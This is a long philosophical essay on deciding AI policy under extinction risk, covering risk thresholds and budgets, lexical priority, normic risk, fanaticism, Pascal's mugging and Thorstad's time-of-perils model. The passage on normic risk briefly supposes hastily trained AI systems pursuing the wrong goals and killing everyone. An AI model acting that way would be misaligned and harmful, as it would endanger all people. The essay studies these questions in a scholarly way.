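### Three ways to treat uncertain harm

The difficulty over small risks predates the debate about AI. In 2006 the philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised it against absolutist moral theories, which forbid certain kinds of action whatever the benefits. In one of their cases, as Huemer describes it, a skier threatens several people's lives, perhaps unintentionally. An absolutist who holds that it is always wrong to kill someone who poses a threat unintentionally must say how sure a rescuer has to be that the skier means harm before killing the skier.

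*Morality Under Risk* (Lee-Stronach, 2018) quotes Jackson and Smith's definition of absolutism, which covers theories that ban an action for a property it has by itself rather than for how it compares with the alternatives. A ban on building any AI that might kill everyone is absolutist in this sense. The two-number rule compares options to find the lowest risk, so it isn't absolutist and never forbids every option.

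Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that every theory that ranks one consideration above any amount of another faces the same problem. He asks what such a theory requires when an act would certainly bring a large ordinary benefit but has some probability p of violating the higher requirement, and he finds three natural answers.

Under zero tolerance, no benefit can justify an act that has any chance of violating the rule. Almost any act might break a promise the person has forgotten, so someone who thinks breaking promises is always wrong would have to conclude that almost every act is wrong. Similarly, a court that must never risk punishing an innocent person would have to stop convicting people, because any defendant might be innocent.

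The two-number rule avoids this result, but like zero tolerance, it lets one goal override all others, which Huemer criticises. He considers the view that producing a great work of art is worth more than any number of small improvements to poor people's lives. Training almost anyone as an artist has some chance of producing a masterpiece, so on this view all charitable money should go to art, and governments should pay for roads and police only as far as great art depends on them. If avoiding extinction has lexical priority, a government should fund hospitals and schools only as far as they help humanity survive. Healthy, educated people probably make extinction less likely, so the budget might still include both. But a treatment that relieved pain without affecting humanity's survival would get nothing as long as spending the money elsewhere would reduce extinction risk at all.

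Zero tolerance could be made less demanding by forbidding only intentional harm, because people usually know what they intend. Huemer replies that the problem returns when someone intentionally harms a person who might be innocent. The restricted rule is even less useful against extinction risk from AI, because developers who don't intend to kill anyone would never break it.

Under maximal tolerance, the prohibition applies only when p is exactly 1. For any lower probability, a large enough benefit can justify the act. Hardly anything is certain, so the prohibition would almost never apply. A company would be permitted to release an AI with a 99% chance of killing everyone if the benefit from the remaining 1% chance were large enough.

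The remaining answer is to set a threshold probability t, above which no benefit can justify the act and below which a large enough benefit can. This is closest to how people usually think about safety. Huemer objects that a threshold violates a principle he calls Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong: if doing A is appropriate whether or not you do B, and doing B is appropriate whether or not you do A, then doing both is appropriate.

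The words "whether or not" exclude cases where one act changes the effects of the other. In Huemer's example, a bomb disposal officer can defuse a bomb by cutting either the red or the blue wire, but cutting both sets it off. Cutting the red wire is right only if she leaves the blue one alone, so the case doesn't violate the principle.

A threshold for AI does violate it. Suppose a government forbids any release of an AI system with more than a 0.5% chance of causing extinction, and developers want to make 100 releases, each with an independent 0.1% chance. Every release passes easily, and if its benefits are large enough, it is permissible whatever happens to the others. The chance that at least one of them causes extinction is

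1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

This is 19 times the limit. If the government assessed the releases as a single programme, it would have to forbid them. A developer could also evade the limit by splitting a release with a 1% risk into ten stages with a risk of about 0.1% each.

The same thing can happen with safety measures. Suppose a project takes priority over other spending only if it cuts extinction risk by at least 0.5 percentage points, and two projects would each cut it by 0.4. Judged separately, neither takes priority, so a large enough ordinary benefit could outweigh either one. Together they cut the risk by 0.8 points, so no ordinary benefit could outweigh them.

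### A cumulative risk budget

The obvious fix is to apply the limit to the combined risk of all releases. If the combined risk may not exceed 0.5%, developers can make five releases with a 0.1% risk each, for a total of about 0.499%, but not a sixth.

Huemer thinks a cumulative limit on risk fails when the series of acts is long. Even if courts convicted only when the chance of innocence was a thousandth of the permitted risk, they would almost certainly punish an innocent person over millions of trials, so the limit would rule out any workable system of criminal justice. The limit's effect also depends on whose acts count. If every court's convictions count, the standard of proof has to rise towards certainty as trials accumulate. If each juror answers only for their own verdicts, a jury whose members had already taken a risk in an earlier trial might need to be 99% sure of guilt, while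 another jury needs to be only 95% sure.

These objections are weaker when applied to extinction risk. It seems absurd for a defendant's fate to depend on what other juries did last year, because each defendant has a separate claim to justice. But humanity can die out only once, and everyone shares the risk, so it makes sense for one developer's permission to depend on how much risk others have already created. If ten companies each had their own 0.5% budget, the total risk could reach about 4.9%. A shared budget would prevent this and remove the advantage of splitting one release into stages.

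A shared budget would also be very strict. To fit 100 equally risky releases under a 0.5% total, each would need a risk of about 0.005%, a twentieth of the original figure. Regulators would need to measure risks that small, agree on how to add them up, and decide how long the budget lasts. A budget that never renews will eventually run out if each year adds even a slight risk, and no release will be permissible after that. A budget that renews each century permits about a 4.9% risk over a thousand years, so the 0.5% limit no longer caps the risk to humanity's long-term future.

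A risk budget is also hard to apply when extinction could come from sources other than AI. In the three-policy example, humanity faces a 5% risk even if nobody builds AI, so every policy exceeds a 0.5% budget that covers all extinction risk. A budget that covers only risk from AI ignores the risk a release would prevent, even when that is greater than the risk it creates. Regulators could count a release's net effect on risk instead, but no policy would meet a 0.5% limit on total risk, so they would have to choose the policy with the lowest risk.

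Even a budget that worked would give avoiding extinction lexical priority only once the 0.5% limit was reached, when regulators would refuse any further risk, whatever the benefit. Until then, they would have to decide which releases got a share of the 0.5%, and the sensible way is to favour those with the largest benefit per unit of risk. That means trading extinction risk against other goods.

Huemer also considers a threshold that limits the risk to each person rather than the total risk. He imagines a soldier who can end a war either by shooting a man who has a 10.1% chance of being innocent, or by having a computer pick one of ten cities at random and killing its million inhabitants. With a limit of 10% per person, the soldier has to destroy the city, because each inhabitant's risk is exactly 10%. Extinction would kill everyone at once, so for AI a limit per person is the same as a limit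 on the total, and the 100 releases exceed both.

### Stefánsson's trilemma

Thresholds and budgets both require a cutoff. Stefánsson argues that wherever the cutoff is set, a lexical model of precaution has one of three faults: it attaches extreme importance to the smallest possible difference, it permits cyclical choices, or it leaves no permissible choice.

A line can fall between outcomes or between probabilities. For outcomes, he uses the example of a government deciding on a lockdown early in the Covid-19 pandemic. It counts x patients needing intensive care as a catastrophe, and its health advisers agree that staying open would lead to at most x − 1. Then another adviser, who is notoriously unreliable, arrives late and predicts x. Because this adviser might be right, no economic gain, however large, can now justify staying open. Yet the two outcomes differ by only one patient. If there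 are x − 1 beds, that patient goes without intensive care, which is a tragedy but does not make the outcomes so radically different.

Stefánsson grants for the sake of argument that extinction differs in kind from near-extinction. This does not help someone who gives priority to avoiding existential catastrophe more broadly, including the collapse of civilisation. Collapse comes in degrees, and if a collapse that leaves 10,000 survivors counts as a catastrophe but one that leaves 10,001 does not, one survivor makes as much difference as one patient did in the lockdown case.

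Setting a limit on acceptable risk causes problems even when the catastrophe is extinction. With a sharp limit of 0.5%, a large benefit can justify a risk of 0.4999%, but no benefit can justify a risk of 0.5001%. A government might prefer a vague limit, under which a 0.1% risk is clearly acceptable and a 1% risk clearly is not, but no increase of a thousandth of a percentage point makes an acceptable risk unacceptable.

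Suppose a company offers 901 versions of an AI system. The least risky has a 0.1% chance of causing extinction. Each later version adds 0.001 percentage points of risk and substantial benefits, so the last has a 1% chance. Since no single step crosses the limit, the government prefers each version to the one before. But it also prefers the least risky version to the last, because a 1% risk is clearly unacceptable. Its preferences form a cycle, which violates transitivity.

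The government could say that for some pairs of neighbouring versions near the limit, it is indeterminate which is better. If it may choose either, it can still go round the cycle. If it may choose neither, it has no permissible choice when those two versions are the only ones available.

The two-number rule has no probability threshold. It avoids cycles and paralysis by letting any increase in extinction risk outweigh any benefit, which Stefánsson suspects Bartha, DesRoches and Steel would accept. He objects on the assumption that a tiny increase in risk is a tiny loss, which requires extinction to be only finitely bad. He cites the philosopher John Broome, who argues that a finite species on a finite planet can suffer only a finite loss. Someone who thinks extinction is infinitely bad would deny that any increase in its probability is trivial, so the trilemma does not refute their view.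 It does count against the view of anyone who thinks extinction is finitely bad but wants lexical priority because it is practical or cautious.

Stefánsson also cautions that the trilemma may matter less in practice, because it relies on unrealistically exact predictions and on long sequences of options that governments rarely face. He accepts that a lexical model may still do better than an expected utility calculation when time and information are limited.

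### Defences of lexical priority

Several philosophers think lexical priority can survive these objections. Most of them discuss the view that one death is worse than any number of mild headaches, but their methods can also be tested on AI policy.

Lazar and Lee-Stronach's *Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (2019) defends the view with orthodox expected utility theory. Martin Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* (2025) describes how this can work. One headache has a utility of −1, two have −1½, three have −1¾, and so on, with each extra headache adding half as much as the one before. The total never reaches −2, so if a death has a utility of −2, no number of headaches is as bad as one. Every utility is finite and continuity holds.

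Under risk, however, this method protects life much less than lexical priority does. Suppose extinction is worth 0, survival without AI is worth 100, and AI's benefits can never raise the value of survival above 120. Extinction would then always lose more than AI could add. Yet if forgoing AI carried no risk, a government that expected benefits close to the maximum would accept almost a 17% chance of extinction to get them, since 120 × 5/6 = 100. Smith adds that the method values people's wellbeing unequally, because the tenth headache counts for far less than the first. Similarly, if AI cured a billion patients, curing the last would count for less than curing the first.

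In *Moral priorities under risk*, Lee-Stronach (2017) keeps the two-number rule but ignores sufficiently improbable outcomes. As Smith explains, an outcome is ignored if the ratio of its probability to that of the same act's most likely outcome is below a cut-off. A release with a 0.1% chance of extinction and a 99.9% chance of survival has a ratio of about 0.001. If the cut-off is 0.005, the government can ignore extinction and judge the release on its benefits.

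If the government ignores small probabilities, avoiding extinction loses its priority when the risk is small, and what counts as small depends on how someone describes the outcomes. Suppose extinction has a probability of 0.1%, and someone divides survival into a thousand equally likely versions according to which industries grow fastest. Each version has a probability of 0.0999%, so extinction becomes the most likely outcome on the list and the government can no longer ignore it. Smith proves that finer descriptions can always change the results in this way. Stefánsson adds that the cut-off for ignoring a probability is precise, so a trivial change in probability can still have extreme consequences.

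Smith proposes a different test for which risks people may ignore, based on how abnormal an outcome would be, meaning how much explanation it would need if it happened. He calls risk measured this way normic risk. A fatal crash on a short drive by a sober driver in a sound car would need explaining, perhaps by a brake failure, so the driver may ignore that risk. Suppose instead that someone picks a painkiller at random from ten million pills, ten of which are poisonous. Picking a poisonous pill is very improbable, but it would need no special explanation, since every pill was equally easy to pick, so by this test nobody may ignore the risk, however many pills there are.

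Unlike probability, abnormality does not shrink when someone divides an outcome into finer ones, because the abnormality of "X or Y" is the lower of X's and Y's. Smith proves that his method's results eventually stabilize as the descriptions get finer.

Whether this method lets someone ignore the risk of extinction from AI depends largely on whether they think extinction would be abnormal, meaning that it would need special explanation. If they expect hastily trained AI systems to pursue the wrong goals, they would not need a special explanation for one of them killing everyone, so they could not ignore the risk however improbable it was. Someone who expects engineers to catch such faults would consider the same event very abnormal and could ignore the risk. People who disagree about how AI is likely to fail would therefore get different answers from the method.

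A more serious problem is that the method can let the government ignore a 9.5% chance of extinction from the 100 releases, and a chance above 99.9% from 10,000 such releases. If extinction would be abnormal enough to ignore after each release, it is also abnormal enough to ignore after all of them, because "at least one causes extinction" is no less abnormal than the least abnormal single case. The method does avoid Huemer's objection, since it treats the programme the same way as its parts.

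Smith acknowledges that his method can let people ignore probable outcomes, finds this troubling, and leaves a full answer for later work. He notes that the threshold can be stricter when the stakes are high, and that his method permits people to ignore such risks but doesn't require it. *Uncertainty, Change, and Three Accounts of Risk* rejects using normic risk in any theory of how people should make decisions.

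Huemer would give up lexical priority instead. If a harm that is certain to happen counts against an act with a finite weight W, a probability p of that harm counts with weight p × W. For extinction, a single release with a 0.1% risk has a weight of W/1,000 against it, and the programme of 100 releases has about 0.095W, whether a regulator assesses the releases one by one or together. An extra risk of one in a million counts for a millionth of W, which a large enough benefit can outweigh. W can still be enormous, since Huemer's proposal sets no upper limit on it.

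## Unbounded value and the fanaticism objection

Huemer's proposal leaves open how large the finite weight on extinction should be. The best-known estimate counts all the people who might live if humanity survives. Their number is finite, but so large that a tiny change in the probability of extinction could outweigh saving millions of lives for certain, a result critics call fanatical.

### Counting future lives

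Bostrom made the argument in 2003 when writing about space settlement. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, quotes his estimate that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, could contain 10²³ biological humans. On Bostrom's "most conservative" estimate, cutting existential risk by one in 10²⁴ would do more good than directly saving 100,000 lives. This requires the future to contain more than 10²⁹ lives, since 10²⁹ × 10⁻²⁴ = 100,000. A population of 10²³ would reach that total in a million generations. Bostrom concluded that standard utilitarians, who judge outcomes by total welfare, should make reducing existential risk their first, second, third and fourth priority.

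In 2013 he used a larger number. Christian Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) quotes his claim that if the future has a 1% chance of containing 10⁵² happy lives, reducing existential risk by a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. A 1% chance of 10⁵² lives is 10⁵⁰ expected lives, and a billionth of a percentage point of those is 10³⁹. A hundred billion times a billion is 10²⁰, so the claim would still hold if the future were 10¹⁹ times smaller.

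Here is an illustrative case with rounder numbers. Suppose humanity's survival would lead to 10³² future lives. A government can either save a million people for certain or pay for a project that cuts the probability of extinction by 10⁻²⁰. The project's expected benefit is

10³² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10¹² lives

which is a million times the benefit of the alternative. But there is a 99.999999999999999999% chance that the project makes no difference, and in that case a million people die for nothing.

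The same number makes delaying AI seem worthwhile even for a tiny reduction in extinction risk. If AI could have prevented all of the roughly 170,000 deaths a day, a ten-year delay would result in about 620 million more deaths. With 10³² lives at stake, the delay would still be worthwhile if it cut extinction risk by more than about six in 10²⁴. In practice, using a finite value this large leads to almost the same policy choices as lexical priority.

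The calculation assumes that utility rises in proportion to the number of lives saved, which expected utility theory doesn't require. *Exceeding Expectations* points out that even if saving twice as many lives is twice as good, the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms allow any degree of caution about gambling with lives. Suppose the utility of saving n lives is the base-10 logarithm of n. Saving a million people then has a utility of 6, while a 10⁻²⁰ chance of saving 10³² has an expected utility of only 32 × 10⁻²⁰, so the government should save the million. But the logarithm is also unbounded, so a 10⁻²⁰ chance would still be better than saving a million people if it could save more than 10 to the power of 6 × 10²⁰ lives, a number far larger than any Bostrom suggests.

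### Pascal's mugging

A swindler could exploit anyone who reasons this way. Suppose an unarmed mugger asks a man for his wallet and promises to bring him something much more valuable tomorrow. The man thinks there is a one in a quadrillion chance the mugger will keep his word. The mugger then offers more than a quadrillion times the wallet's value, and if the man maximises expected utility, he hands it over. If his utility is unbounded, the mugger can always name a large enough prize.

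This puzzle is called Pascal's mugging, though unlike Pascal's wager it involves no infinite values. According to *A response to Matthews on AI Risk*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, came up with it and presented it as an unsolved problem, without recommending paying the mugger. Bostrom published a version in 2009 as an argument against taking such gambles, although his own case for reducing existential risk also multiplies small probabilities by huge numbers of lives.

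The man could reply that larger promises are less believable. If the probability he assigns to a promise falls faster than the promised reward grows, the expected gain stays small and he can keep his wallet. This reply is often reasonable, but expected utility theory doesn't guarantee that a person's probabilities will fall that quickly. The reply is also harder to apply to humanity's future, because Bostrom's numbers come from estimates of how many people the reachable universe could support, whereas the mugger can make up any number.

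### The trilemma

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that refusing gambles like these is less simple than it may seem. In its example, someone on their deathbed has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by a thousandth of its previous value.

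| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Probability of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 10 | 10¹⁰ | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 36.8% |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 0.0045% |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Every trade looks good, but someone who accepts all 50,000 will almost certainly die that night. The general argument has four steps:

1. Start with a good outcome that is certain.
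2. Suppose that a large enough increase in a prize can always make up for a slight fall in its probability. Then some slightly less likely prize is better than the certain outcome.
3. Repeat the trade until the probability is as low as you like. Each gamble is better than the one before.
4. If "better than" is transitive, the last gamble is better than the certain outcome.

The conclusion is fanaticism, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness: for any sure good and any chance above zero, however small, that chance of some finite prize is better than the sure good. We can avoid this conclusion only by rejecting transitivity or the supposition in step 2, and a theory without that supposition is timid. The argument doesn't assume expected utility theory. Someone who maximises expected utility is fanatical exactly when their utility has no upper bound. There is then always a prize worth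 more than, for example, a trillion times the sure good, so a one-in-a-trillion chance of that prize is better. If their utility is bounded, they are timid instead.

A government that gave up transitivity could pay for a series of policy changes and end up with the policy it started with. Timidity looks more attractive, but less so when the probabilities involved are all fairly ordinary. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a raffle with a 10% chance of starting a machine that saves 1,000 people. Suppose an upgraded machine, once started, has a 99% chance of saving 10,000 people and a 1% chance of saving 999. The upgrade is clearly worth having. The next upgrade raises the larger number to 100,000 and lowers the smaller to 998. After 1,000 upgrades, the machine, once started, has a 99% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people and a 1% chance of saving nobody, so the overall chance of saving anyone has fallen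 from 10% to 9.9%. A theory that is timid in this case ranks the final machine no higher than the original. It therefore implies that at least one upgrade is not an improvement, even though, once the machine started, that upgrade would almost certainly save ten times as many people and at worst save one fewer.

A similar trilemma applies to losses. Someone who is timid about losses will sometimes refuse to shrink a possible catastrophe to a trillionth of its size if doing so makes it very slightly more likely. Beckstead and Thomas find this even less plausible than timidity about gains. Russell calls the alternative negative fanaticism, the view that for any finite loss and any probability, there is a larger finite loss so bad that suffering the smaller one for certain is better than risking the larger one at that probability. Accepting any finite loss to prevent extinction, however small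 the risk, would be an example if extinction were a large enough loss.

Fanaticism also brings back the problem of infinite values. A fanatic holds that a one-in-a-trillion chance of some finite prize is better than a good life for certain. An infinite prize would be better still, so the same chance of an infinite prize is also better than the good life. This reasoning works for any probability and any finite good, so a fanatic must prefer even the slightest chance of an infinite reward to any finite one. Treating the loss from extinction as finite therefore avoids the paralysis that comes from valuing it at minus infinity only if infinite outcomes are impossible or some further rule deals with them.

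### Arguments for accepting fanaticism

Most people who accept fanaticism do so because they already rank options by expected value. Wilkinson (2020) argues for it on other grounds in *In defense of fanaticism*. He begins with a donor who can spend $2,000 either to buy mosquito nets that will certainly save one person from malaria, or to fund research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research has a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible. Wilkinson shares the intuition that the donor should buy the nets, even though expected value theory favours the research at odds of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

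But he doesn't trust intuitions about small probabilities. In studies he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when the chance of a false match was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in 1,000,000. Many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk, and others would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of catastrophic loss. These mistakes show that people often treat different small probabilities alike, but not that the right response to a chance of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ is to multiply it by the size of the prize.

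Wilkinson's main arguments concern the consequences of rejecting fanaticism. One is the chain of attractive trades. Another is that people who reject fanaticism must either rank pairs of gambles with the same structure inconsistently or let arbitrarily small differences in probability decide the ranking. He puts most weight on a third argument, that events unaffected by a choice, including events in ancient Egypt, would play an odd role in how these people evaluate it.

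Wilkinson's *Egyptology and Fanaticism* sets out a version adapted from Beckstead and Thomas. In the table's illustrative numbers, a "trillion" policy has a 10% chance of producing a trillion happy lives, and a "thousand" policy has a 0.01% chance of producing a thousand. Whichever policy the government chooses, there is also a 10% chance that a thousand extra people lived happily beside the Nile long ago, and they did so in exactly the cases where the trillion policy would succeed.

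| | 10% | 0.01% | 89.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trillion policy | 1 trillion | 0 | 0 |
| Thousand policy | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Ancient Egypt | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Trillion policy and Egypt | 1 trillion + 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Thousand policy and Egypt | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

The trillion policy is obviously better, since it offers a greater chance of more lives. But once the table includes Egypt, the choice is between a 10% chance of slightly over a trillion lives and a 10.01% chance of a thousand. Choosing the trillion policy now means accepting a slightly lower probability for many more lives, the kind of trade that a timid theory must sometimes reject. So for some set of numbers like these, a timid government would prefer the trillion policy if it ignored Egypt, but not if it counted Egypt. No policy today can affect ancient Egypt, so it seems absurd that a government would need to know what happened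 there to choose between policies.

Wilkinson's "Indology" argument, named after the study of ancient India, adds a point about learning. Kosonen explains it in *Expected Value Fanaticism* with an example about a distant planet. Suppose someone can create one happy life for certain or take a two-in-a-million chance of creating 999,999. They don't know how many happy lives the planet contains. There is a two-in-a-million chance that it has none, and a one-in-a-million chance of each number from 1 to 999,998. The gamble succeeds exactly when the planet has none.

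If they take the safe option, the total across both places is 1 with a probability of two in a million, and each number from 2 to 999,999 with a probability of one in a million. If they gamble, the total is each number from 1 to 999,998 with a probability of one in a million, and 999,999 with a probability of two in a million. The gamble differs only in moving a one-in-a-million chance from the lowest total to the highest. It is therefore better by stochastic dominance, the principle that an option is better if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value and a higher chance of reaching some level.

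Someone who rejects fanaticism might still choose the safe option after learning how many lives the distant planet contains, whatever the number. But then they would prefer the gamble now while knowing that they would prefer the safe option once they learned the number. If they want to avoid this and think that known facts about the planet shouldn't affect the choice, they have to accept the gamble. The same construction works for smaller probabilities and larger prizes.

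### Replies to Wilkinson

Russell finds neither the Egyptology nor the Indology argument persuasive. The Egyptology argument depends on separability, the principle that adding the same unaffected prospect to two options never changes their ranking. Russell shows that separability conflicts with stochastic dominance when lotteries can have infinitely many outcomes.

His example begins with lottery W, in which someone flips a coin until it lands heads. W creates two happy lives if the first heads comes on the first flip, four if it comes on the second, eight if it comes on the third, and so on. Lotteries X and Y have the same probabilities as W, but each prize is one life smaller: 1, 3, 7 and so on. By stochastic dominance, W is better than both X and Y. By separability, W's result here and the same result in a distant galaxy are better than X here and Y there.

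Russell then links X and Y with one extra coin flip. If the coin lands heads, X gives one life and Y gives twice W's prize minus one. If it lands tails, they swap. The separate probabilities for X and Y are unchanged, but together they always create exactly twice W's prize, the same total as W in both places. If only the number of lives matters, two options that create the same number in every case can't differ in value. Separability and stochastic dominance therefore can't both be true in general, and any argument that relies on both is unsound.

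Russell adds that the Indology argument relies on a general principle about learning that is also inconsistent with fanaticism. He doesn't conclude that fanaticism is false. Restricted versions of the same principles still support it, and he finds all the remaining consistent views very strange. *Ethics*, which published Wilkinson's original defence, later published another reply, Bottomley and Williamson's *On the Offense against Fanaticism* (2024).

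Wilkinson concedes that the strong version of the Egyptology argument fails but argues that a more careful version survives. Kosonen describes one possible restriction, which applies separability only to prospects with finitely many outcomes. This excludes W but keeps the table about ancient Egypt. The restriction is plausible, since most paradoxes about infinity don't undermine ordinary reasoning. But separability was appealing because events nobody can affect seem irrelevant in every case, so restricting it makes the argument less compelling. If such events can matter when a prospect has infinitely many outcomes, a defender has to explain why they never matter when it has finitely many.

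### Large risks and small effects

Fanaticism concerns tiny probabilities, but many people who worry about AI think the risk of extinction is several per cent. Russell gives the example of Kayla, who has a mild cough. It is probably an allergy, but she misses her mother's birthday party because there is a small chance that she has COVID-19 and would infect her grandfather. Missing the party is sensible even though it will probably achieve nothing.

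In the three-policy example, the risk of extinction is two percentage points lower if we wait than if we build now. With about eight billion people alive, that is a difference of 160 million expected deaths. A government can take this seriously without counting future people or taking a view on one-in-a-trillion chances. But if it also counts 10³² future lives, the benefits of AI become irrelevant to the choice, even at these ordinary probabilities. The fanaticism objection doesn't address this problem, because it comes from the size of the stakes.

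The objection also applies to what one person or one policy can achieve. At a conference of effective altruists, people who try to do as much good as possible with their time and money, some attendees told the journalist Dylan Matthews that reducing AI risk was enormously important however small the chance of success. Matthews objected that nobody could tell a 10⁻¹⁵ chance of success from a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance. *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* agreed that people should stop using the attendees' argument, but said that uncertainty about AI was no reason to assume such low numbers. It compared AI safety work to volunteering for a US presidential campaign, where the chance of changing the result is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million, and nobody dismisses volunteers as victims of Pascal's mugging.

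One reader who commented on the response objected that the case for a $1,000 donation depended on a minimum chance of success that nobody could justify, and that current donations might achieve essentially nothing.

Whether a small effect is suspicious depends on where it comes from. Suppose there is good evidence that a $10 billion safety programme would cut extinction risk by one percentage point. A $1,000 donation would pay for a ten-millionth of the programme and, on average, cut the risk by one in a billion. With eight billion people alive, that would save about eight lives in expectation. Ten million such donations would pay for the whole programme, so it would be odd to think the programme a bargain but each donation worthless. The donor is in much the same position as the campaign volunteer.

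A 10⁻²⁰ cut in extinction risk is different if no larger programme has a well-supported effect. The figure might then be the difference between a guess at how much a project would help and a guess at how much it would harm, for instance by speeding up AI development. Neither guess is nearly that precise, so the project could just as easily increase the risk. With 10³² lives at stake, getting the direction wrong would turn an expected gain of 10¹² lives into an expected loss of the same size. Russell notes that people already face such choices, because money that could prevent thousands of malaria cases could instead go to very slightly reducing the risk of a catastrophe from AI, pandemics or climate change.

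### Risking extinction for a vast prize

The large numbers that have supported caution so far can support recklessness just as strongly. Kosonen asks us to pick any finitely good outcome and call it Utopia. Fanaticism implies that, however small the chance, a chance of some sufficiently better "Mega Utopia" would be preferable to Utopia for certain.

Suppose that never building AI would certainly lead to 10³² future lives. Building it would have a 10⁻²⁰ chance of leading to 10⁵³ lives, perhaps because the AI found a way to run far more minds on the same matter, and would otherwise kill everyone. The expected number of lives is 10³³ if the government builds AI and 10³² if it doesn't, so a government that maximised expected lives would choose almost certain extinction. In a growth model by the economist Charles Jones, one common unbounded utility function similarly makes any extinction risk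 below 100% acceptable in return for infinite consumption.

A cautious government could answer that waiting keeps the larger future available, since people who survive can build AI later at better odds. That answer assumes the benefits will still be available later. It fails if someone assigns even a small probability to a large enough benefit that only immediate development could secure. Schell wanted the immensity of extinction to rule out gambling with humanity's survival, but if utility has no upper limit, an even larger benefit can require the gamble.

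### How large is the future?

Bostrom's numbers describe how many people could live if humanity survived for a very long time. If the risk of extinction stays high, humanity probably won't survive that long. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, uses a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski to work out how much this matters. In the simplest version, every century of human life has the same value v, and every century carries the same risk r of extinction. The chance of surviving i centuries is (1 − r)ⁱ, so the expected value of the future is

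v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

The future is worth only four centuries if the risk is 20% per century, and 999 if it is 0.1%. Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford gave a median estimate of 19% for extinction by then, so 20% is close to what some of the people most worried about extinction estimate.

Now suppose a policy cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. Surviving it is worth v/r, which is v for the century itself plus v(1 − r)/r for everything after it. The policy is therefore worth fr × v/r = fv. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth only one century of human life, and halving a 20% risk is worth the same as halving a 2% risk. A high risk that continues for ever means there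 is less future to save, so in this model it does not strengthen the case for reducing the risk by a given fraction, although people who think the risk is high often believe it does.

If each century contains ten billion lives and the extinction risk is 20% per century, surviving this century is worth 5 × 10¹⁰ lives. The illustrative project, which cuts the risk by 10⁻²⁰, then saves 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ expected lives, compared with 10¹² in the original calculation, so the government should clearly save the million people. For ten billion lives per century to add up to 10³² future lives, the risk would have to be about 10⁻²² per century.

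The simple model may underestimate growth, so Thorstad also lets the value of a century increase over time. The tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as this one under linear growth and a hundred times as much under quadratic growth. The table gives the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, in multiples of the present century's value.

| Risk per century | Constant value | Linear growth | Quadratic growth |
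|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 2% | 0.1 | 5 | 495 |
| 0.2% | 0.1 | 50 | 49,950 |
| 0.02% | 0.1 | 500 | about 5 million |

Growth can make the stakes astronomical, but only if the risk is low. Even if value grew with the cube of time, as Ng's argument about space settlement allows, the result at a 20% risk would be only about 60 centuries. Assuming that a policy lowers the risk in every future century doesn't raise the stakes much either. *High risk, low reward*, a later version of Thorstad's paper, calculates that cutting a 20% risk by a tenth in all centuries would be worth five-ninths of the present century, and cutting it by nine-tenths would be worth 45 centuries. These large benefits could justify spending a great deal on safety, but they would not outweigh every other good.

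Someone who thinks the risk is high can still defend astronomical stakes by arguing that it will soon fall. On this view, humanity is living through a "time of perils" in which it has gained the power to destroy itself but has not yet learned to control that power. If the perilous period lasts N centuries and the future after it is worth S, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth roughly

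f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × S

Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% a century now and will later fall to 0.01%, so that humanity could then expect to survive about 10,000 more centuries (S). If the danger lasts only for this century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth adds about 200 centuries to humanity's expected future. If the danger lasts for twenty centuries, the same cut adds only about three, because humanity will probably die out before reaching safety. Thorstad thinks the time of perils hypothesis, that risk is high now but will later fall sharply, is probably false. Supporters of advanced AI might argue that AI would end the dangerous period sooner, while opponents could answer that AI is the main reason the period is so dangerous.

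The stakes can remain large even for someone who doubts the hypothesis. Suppose someone gives it a 1% chance of being true, and thinks that if it is, the risk will fall to one in a billion per century after this one. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 200,000 centuries in expectation. If the probability is instead one in a trillion and the later risk is 10⁻³⁰ per century, the same cut is worth about 2 × 10¹⁶ centuries. As with the mugger's promises, a person with unbounded utility can dismiss these possibilities only if their probability falls at least as fast as the length of the safe future grows.

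## Capping value and ignoring very small probabilities

A tiny probability can decide a choice only if the possible gain or loss is large enough to offset it. One way to keep tiny probabilities from deciding choices is to cap utility, so that no future, however large, is worth more than a fixed amount. Another is to treat probabilities below some threshold as zero. Under either rule, a government would save a million people for certain rather than pay for a 10⁻²⁰ cut in extinction risk, but it would still take a 5% risk of extinction seriously.

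### A ceiling on the value of the future

A simple utility function with a ceiling is

U = 1 − e^(−n/N)

where n is the number of future lives and N controls how quickly extra lives lose value. Immediate extinction scores 0, and no future scores more than 1. The table sets N at 10¹⁰, or ten billion lives.

| Future lives if humanity survives | Utility | Expected loss from a 5% extinction risk | Value of cutting the risk by 10⁻²⁰ |
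|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.55 | 0.028 | 5.5 × 10⁻²¹ |
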